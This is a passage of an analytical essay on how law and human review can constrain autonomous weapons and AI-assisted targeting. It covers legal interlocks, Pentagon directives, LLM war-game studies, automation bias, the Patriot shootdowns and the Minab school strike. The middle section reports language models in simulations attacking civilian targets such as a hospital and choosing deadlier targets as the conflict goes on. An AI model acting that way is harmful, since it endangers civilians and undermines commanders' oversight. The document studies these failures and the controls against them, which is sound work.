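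*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that is closer to Arkin's idea of a check between the machine and the trigger. A planner writes a mission order in the usual military format and attaches machine-readable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, what the system may or may not do, and any notice it must give. An officer's approval of the plan gives the clauses legal and cryptographic force.

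A separate component, the "legal interlock", then checks each act against the clauses before the system performs it. The interlock can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. For specified kinds of attack, a clause can require several officers to agree, each with a separately run interlock, so that a hacker who took over one component could not authorize fire.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional rescue drone searching mountains where it will probably lose its radio link. Before launch, the drone receives four clauses. A dedicated chip checks every manoeuvre against them and blocks any that falls outside them, with or without a link. When the drone regains contact, it sends back a record of each decision the chip made, and a remote system checks these records against two further clauses.

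The proposal improves on the governor mainly by recording who approved each rule and which version was in force. It does not make the rules easier to translate into exact conditions. Such conditions suit a flight path through mountains, but a clause about hostile intent would still need a measurable substitute. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

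### Stopping without a link

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

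Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the 2012 version mentioned only a time limit, and that "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than the earlier "ensure". Another change makes the text slightly stricter by requiring a weapon to "obtain" an operator's input rather than "seek" it, which makes it clearer that an unanswered request is not permission.

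A weapon without a link cannot get input from an operator, so it has to end the engagement when it reaches a limit. But this clause does not require it to stop just because it has lost the link. If the drone over the valley loses contact at 11:00 and its commander intended it to search for targets until noon even without contact, the clause lets it continue for another hour. In the example, it flies home only because the commander's order requires it.

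How a weapon can end an engagement also depends on how far the attack has gone. A drone that is still searching can turn back. A missile with a 20-second flight time has to launch by 11:59:40 to land before noon, and after that it can break off the attack only if it can still steer, perhaps by diving into a field chosen beforehand. Cherry and Johnson mention a self-driving car as another system with geographic limits and a mechanism to hand control to a person. If the person doesn't respond, the car can pull over, but a one-way attack drone has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will blow itself up in the air, crash in an empty place or land with its fuse switched off.

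A weapon out of contact also acts on permission that may be out of date. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 2% chance of an event that would make the commander call off the attack, such as a local truce or the arrival of refugees. Over an hour the chance rises to about 11%. The commander can reduce the risk by giving the weapon permission that expires after ten minutes unless a new signal from headquarters renews it. Blycha and colleagues use a similar arrangement. A cancellation reaches their drone only when the link returns, but even without the link, the drone's authority ends at limits set before launch.

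Short permissions are a military disadvantage because an enemy can stop every weapon in the area by jamming the link for ten minutes. A commander who expects jamming will therefore be tempted to let permissions last an hour, or to remove the limit on time without contact.

### Language models that know the rules

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, bring a different problem because they can read a rule of engagement as written. Armed forces want them mainly for planning, and the American project Thunderforge uses them to draft operations plans and compare courses of action. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents that would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A model that proposes unlawful targets could still mislead the people who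 make those decisions.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested the models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an aerial conflict for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were attacks, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

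| Model | Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average number of such attacks per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The difference in the average number of attacks was statistically significant only between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5. The region had no detectable effect on attacks on civilian targets.

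The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns could take 252 actions, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 attacks on civilian targets. Even LLaMA 3.1 made fewer than four. But a ban on attacking hospitals allows none. Gemini 2.5 made about 27 attacks on civilian targets, all in five of its 30 simulations, so an army that tested it in only five simulations would have had about a 40% chance of seeing none and might have concluded that the model was safe.

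The models also chose deadlier targets over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll based on three real incidents, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each target's estimate stayed the same, so the rise came from which targets the models chose. Retaliation may be one reason, since each country was reacting to attacks by the others.

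Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many attack options may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The study also tested publicly available models, not versions that an army had adapted. The results are better evidence that models differ from one another, and that their behavior changes during a conflict, than of how often a military system would propose bombing a hospital.

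Models do much better when they only have to answer questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and put them to 21 models. Average scores ranged from about 81% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33% for guessing. A few models refused some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters.

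Both studies tested GPT-4o. It answered about 95% of the questions correctly but attacked a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. A high score is therefore little reassurance about conduct, though the tasks were too different to prove that the model broke rules it had understood.

One of the ARMOR questions is about the main constraint on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognizing the legal formula, without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive for that target, which a commander would need to know. The question also makes it obvious that a legal rule is at stake. During a simulated war, a model has to recognize this for itself while it pursues other aims.

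To test obedience, researchers could give a model an explicit rule, make breaking it militarily useful, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the rule over many turns. Neither study did that. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that came closer, by giving models unlawful targeting orders and counting how often they refused. But a model that refuses plainly unlawful orders might still gradually choose worse targets in a long conflict without such an order.

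Both studies also tested older or smaller models. The newer models in ARMOR 2025 include GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are small versions built for speed and low cost. Neither study included the flagship models of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how those models would behave.

An army need not rely on a model to follow the rules, because it can put a separate check after the model, as Arkin did. In Drinkall's simulations, a simple filter could have prevented all attacks on the five civilian targets by removing them from the list, because the simulation labels every target. Outside a simulation, a no-strike list can supply labels for known hospitals but not for a cellar where a family took shelter last night. The filter would also have left dual-use targets on the list. The models attacked these about 15 to 17 times per simulation, and deciding whether to attack them requires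 judging whether the harm would be excessive.

### Who may change the limits

Suppose the drone's limits work perfectly, and at 10:30 the commander decides that a limit of two expected deaths is too strict. He raises it to 20, much as Israel's high command did for its air force on 7 October 2023, and the drone enforces the new limit.

An army can still decide who may loosen each limit. It could let the drone's operator tighten any limit, but require a brigade commander's code to raise the casualty limit and a general's code to open one of the villages to attack. Blycha and colleagues propose something similar, in which each level of command can pass down only part of its own authority.

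The minimum match score needs the same protection as the casualty limit, because a technician could lower it from 0.95 to 0.85 without anyone seeing this as a change to the rules of engagement.

Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon can waive the review in certain cases. A commander who raises a casualty limit within the approved range would not normally trigger a new review.

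The directive's policy section requires that relevant staff be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources, but it does not specifically require a log of changes to settings. Australia's policy is more explicit about responsibility. According to Blycha and colleagues, it requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each military function that uses AI, and a written record whenever that accountability passes to someone else.

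A useful log would record each change to a setting, with the old and new values, the time, the officer who made the change and the reason. If the drone kills 15 people, an investigator could find out whether its estimate was wrong or whether somebody had raised the limit an hour earlier. The log should also record each use of an emergency mode, such as a looser setting for self-defence, so that a reviewer can tell if a unit uses it for nearly every strike, as Talon Anvil reportedly did with its self-defence rule.

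The record also has to survive. If the only copy is on the drone, it may be lost in a crash, and if the unit keeps the only copy, the officers it incriminates may be able to delete it.

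## What human approval and headquarters review add

A log of changed settings helps an investigator after an attack. A person who reviews the target beforehand may be able to stop the attack, but only if they have information that the machine or the local unit lacked and enough time to examine the target.

### Minutes per target

If a headquarters divides its staff's time equally among the targets, the time for each one is

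reviewers × minutes worked ÷ targets

Twenty reviewers who each work 12 hours have a total of 14,400 minutes, which allows 14.4 minutes per target if there are 1,000 targets and under a minute and a half if there are 10,000. One Israeli officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target from Lavender. At that rate, the same twenty people could approve 43,200 names in a day, more than the 37,000 that the system had reportedly marked.

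These figures assume that one person reviews each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer from the same staff of twenty must all review each of the 1,000 targets, each reviewer has less than five minutes per target.

A headquarters can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are radars and launchers in open country that need only two minutes each. That leaves 12,600 minutes for the other 100 targets, or more than two hours each. But this works only if the staff sort the targets correctly. A school that the records list as a barracks on a military base may get only two minutes of review.

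Software that speeds up target preparation could give reviewers more time for each target, but commanders may ask for more targets instead. Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their war with Iran, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, suspects that people can no longer fully verify targets at this pace. The number of targets hit can't prove that on its own, because it doesn't show how many people reviewed them or how long preparations had been under way.

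### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers with plenty of time may still accept whatever the software proposes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice when one should follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with some or all of the identifying features hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.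 Participants did not know that half of the recommendations were wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. Because the recommendations were right or wrong at random, about half of them must have contradicted the participant's first answer. If participants changed their answer only when contradicted, they did so in nearly half of those rounds.

Deferring to the adviser was often reasonable, because participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so the 23% measures reliance on advice in general, not just automation bias.

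Their main finding is that people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to switch to follow it. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people at the bottom and 16% for people at the top of an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They attribute the peak to people who know enough about AI to feel confident but too little to recognize its limits. If they are right, a short course on AI could make a targeting analyst more deferential than no course at all. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what a course would do.

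Participants also deferred to human advisers. They followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training", but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training. A headquarters that replaced its software with a respected analyst might therefore have much the same problem.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. There seem to be two reasons to expect military operators to do the task differently. They train for months to recognize aircraft, and an operator who could be blamed for letting an enemy missile through might rely on the machine more heavily than a volunteer would. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect a difference and argue that these limitations matter little, because fairly junior personnel do this kind of task.

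The experiment also differed from most target review in that participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably helped them. A reviewer at a headquarters usually sees the proposed target before forming a judgment. An army could copy the experiment's order for at least some targets by asking an analyst what a building looks like before showing how the database lists it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

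During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started it, and an organizational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings made it worse.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Besides the faulty equipment, the inquiry blamed factors including overly broad classification criteria and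 training that had not prepared the crew to spot false alarms.

A US Defense Science Board task force later criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, when hesitating could be fatal. But Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew thousands of aircraft, so a fast-moving object on the screen was far more likely to be friendly than the training assumed.

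The person who approved the shot at the Tornado had almost no information that the software lacked. The battery was operating without its normal link to headquarters because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. A headquarters with more information about the air traffic might have known that a British aircraft was on its way home. That extra information is the best argument for central review in such cases, since a senior officer looking at the same screen as the crew would probably have made the same mistake.

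### The strike on the school in Minab

In Iran in February 2026, headquarters did review the targets. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

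The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, and by 2018 they showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school was labelled on online maps and had its own website, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility seven years later.

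Analysts had not finished updating the database when the war began. They had started with mobile and more dangerous targets and left fixed sites such as the school for later, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. This order makes sense if the danger is that a target has moved, but a fixed building's use can change, and fixed buildings are also the easiest targets to check in advance.

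Three sources told CNN that the US targeting systems warned that some records were out of date and needed review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Senior commanders reportedly approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The names of the officers who approved that strike are not public. A Bulgarian account of the same reporting, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* (2026), adds that a flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If CNN's sources are right, the system referred old records to senior officers, who approved their use despite the warnings.

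AI played a part, but there is no public evidence that it chose the school on its own or mistook it for a barracks in an image. Staff at Central Command entered the site into the Maven system with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the list-building that used to take hours. Officials told Bloomberg that some of them relied on the system too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this.

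Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The company may have had no duty to provide this check earlier, but staff who believed they already had it would have had less reason to check the intelligence themselves. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, claimed humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. They could have had that authority and still misunderstood what the software did for them.

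Bloomberg's sources say that staff wrongly expected software to warn them about old data. That is hard to reconcile with the account of CNN's sources, who describe warnings that commanders saw and set aside. Both could be accurate if the warnings appeared in the database but not on the screens that most staff used. Only the full investigation could settle this.

Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then down to one person, did not review the site. Officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

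### The death toll and the official inquiries

Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead. The local prosecutor's office counted 156 dead, including 120 children, figures Amnesty International also uses. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, who objected that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed the figures and that the number of new graves did not match them. The United States has not confirmed a toll. Amnesty's figures may come from the prosecutor, so their agreement is weak evidence that the prosecutor's count is right.

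Zand also said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. Even if she is right about the pupils, they were civilians and their school was not a military objective.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon declined to comment. The finding is surprising because the missiles were precise and someone had aimed them at a particular building, which looks more like misidentification than an indiscriminate attack. One possible reading is that an attacker who ignores strong signs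 that its information is out of date has not actually directed the attack at a specific military objective.

The Pentagon's inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, had been nearly complete for months when the mission reported. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by early December.

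### Why several reviews can miss the same error

Central review is supposed to be safer because many people review each target. A target selected by US forces normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If five reviewers each independently catch half of all mistakes, only about 3% of mistakes get past all five. But if all five rely on the same incorrect database entry, the fifth is no more likely to notice the error than the first. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard can correctly approve the target based on that information, even if the information is wrong.

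A useful reviewer therefore needs a different source. An online map would have been enough to raise doubts about the school. Checking 1,000 targets this way, at ten minutes each, would take 14 people a 12-hour day. This would have been feasible even for the war's first day, which had more than 1,000 targets, but the staff would have needed to start before the final rush and to have an officer willing to remove targets from the list.

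The NDTV report on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine suggests that software could do some of this work. Under the doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to check whether information about a target is true. Such a comparison might have found the analyst's 2019 note if somebody had connected the two systems.

### Approval, veto or limits in advance

The person in charge can either approve each target, watch the machine and stop it when necessary, or approve only the limits within which it selects targets. In its doctrine, the Pentagon expects to move from approving each target towards supervising the machine. The ICRC would combine limits set in advance with supervision wherever feasible.

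| | Approve each target | Supervise with a veto | Approve only the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can catch | A wrong target, if the person has better information than the machine | Visible changes just before impact, such as a bus arriving | Too large an area, too broad a target profile or too high a casualty limit |
| Cannot catch | An error in a record that the person also relies on | An error that looks normal on the screen | A civilian object that fits the profile and is inside the area |
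| If the person is too busy | The attack waits | The attack goes ahead | No effect after launch |
| If the link fails | The attack does not happen | Depends on what the designers chose | The weapon continues within its limits |

The main difference between approval and a veto, shown in the third row, is what happens when the officer is overloaded. If each attack needs the officer's consent, attacks are delayed, although superiors may then press the officer to approve targets without examining them. If the machine attacks unless the officer objects, attacks go ahead unchecked.

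Suppose one supervisor watches ten weapons. Each starts an attack at random, about once every ten minutes, and gives 30 seconds' warning. The supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each attack. Attacks average one a minute, so checking them should take only half of the supervisor's time. But about 39% of attacks will begin less than 30 seconds after another one, when the supervisor may still be busy. The army could reduce this problem by delaying each attack until the supervisor is free to check it, but the veto would then be close to approval.

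A veto can still be valuable when someone is watching the target itself. Early press reports described two strikes on the Minab school about 40 minutes apart, but Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, quote a munitions researcher who thought the school and the base had been hit at almost the same time. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, a supervisor with a live view of the school might have prevented the second one. If the missiles arrived together, a veto would have helped only if the supervisor had seen the children before the first one hit.

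Limits set in advance can prevent a whole class of mistakes, though they are poor at catching individual ones. A rule against striking any building without an analyst's review of images from the past six months would have kept the school off the target list until an analyst had seen its playground. The warnings that CNN's sources described were a weaker form of this rule because a senior officer could waive them. To make such a limit hold under pressure, a commander could require new images before any waiver, or give the power to waive it to an officer who is not responsible for filling the list.

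### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "meaningful human control" of weapons, which campaigners often call for, is the wrong standard for armed forces. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages them closely. They expect that person's role to change from control to command as machines become more capable and one soldier directs more of them.

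Hepworth and colleagues take their distinction between command and control from Australian military doctrine. Control is authority over part of what subordinates do, mainly how they carry out orders. Command is broader and includes responsibility, leadership and accountability for the result. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. A commander would state an operation's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable level of risk. The machine would then act within those bounds while the commander monitored progress.

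This mostly resembles approving limits in advance, with some supervision added. Its advantage is that people have time to do it. A commander who cannot examine 10,000 targets can still think hard about how much risk is acceptable, and investigators can later hold the commander to that decision.

But mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that its principles don't transfer neatly to machines. Their list includes trust, shared understanding and initiative, and for several of the principles they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet them. Where a machine can't meet a principle, the commander has to set exact limits instead, including limits for situations that nobody has thought of.

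A commander's intent can also lead subordinates to make mistakes. Before the attack on Iran, the administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Officers who approved old records to fill the first day's list understood this aim. A machine that interpreted this aim equally well might have approved them too, unless the commander had also limited the age of the evidence for a target.
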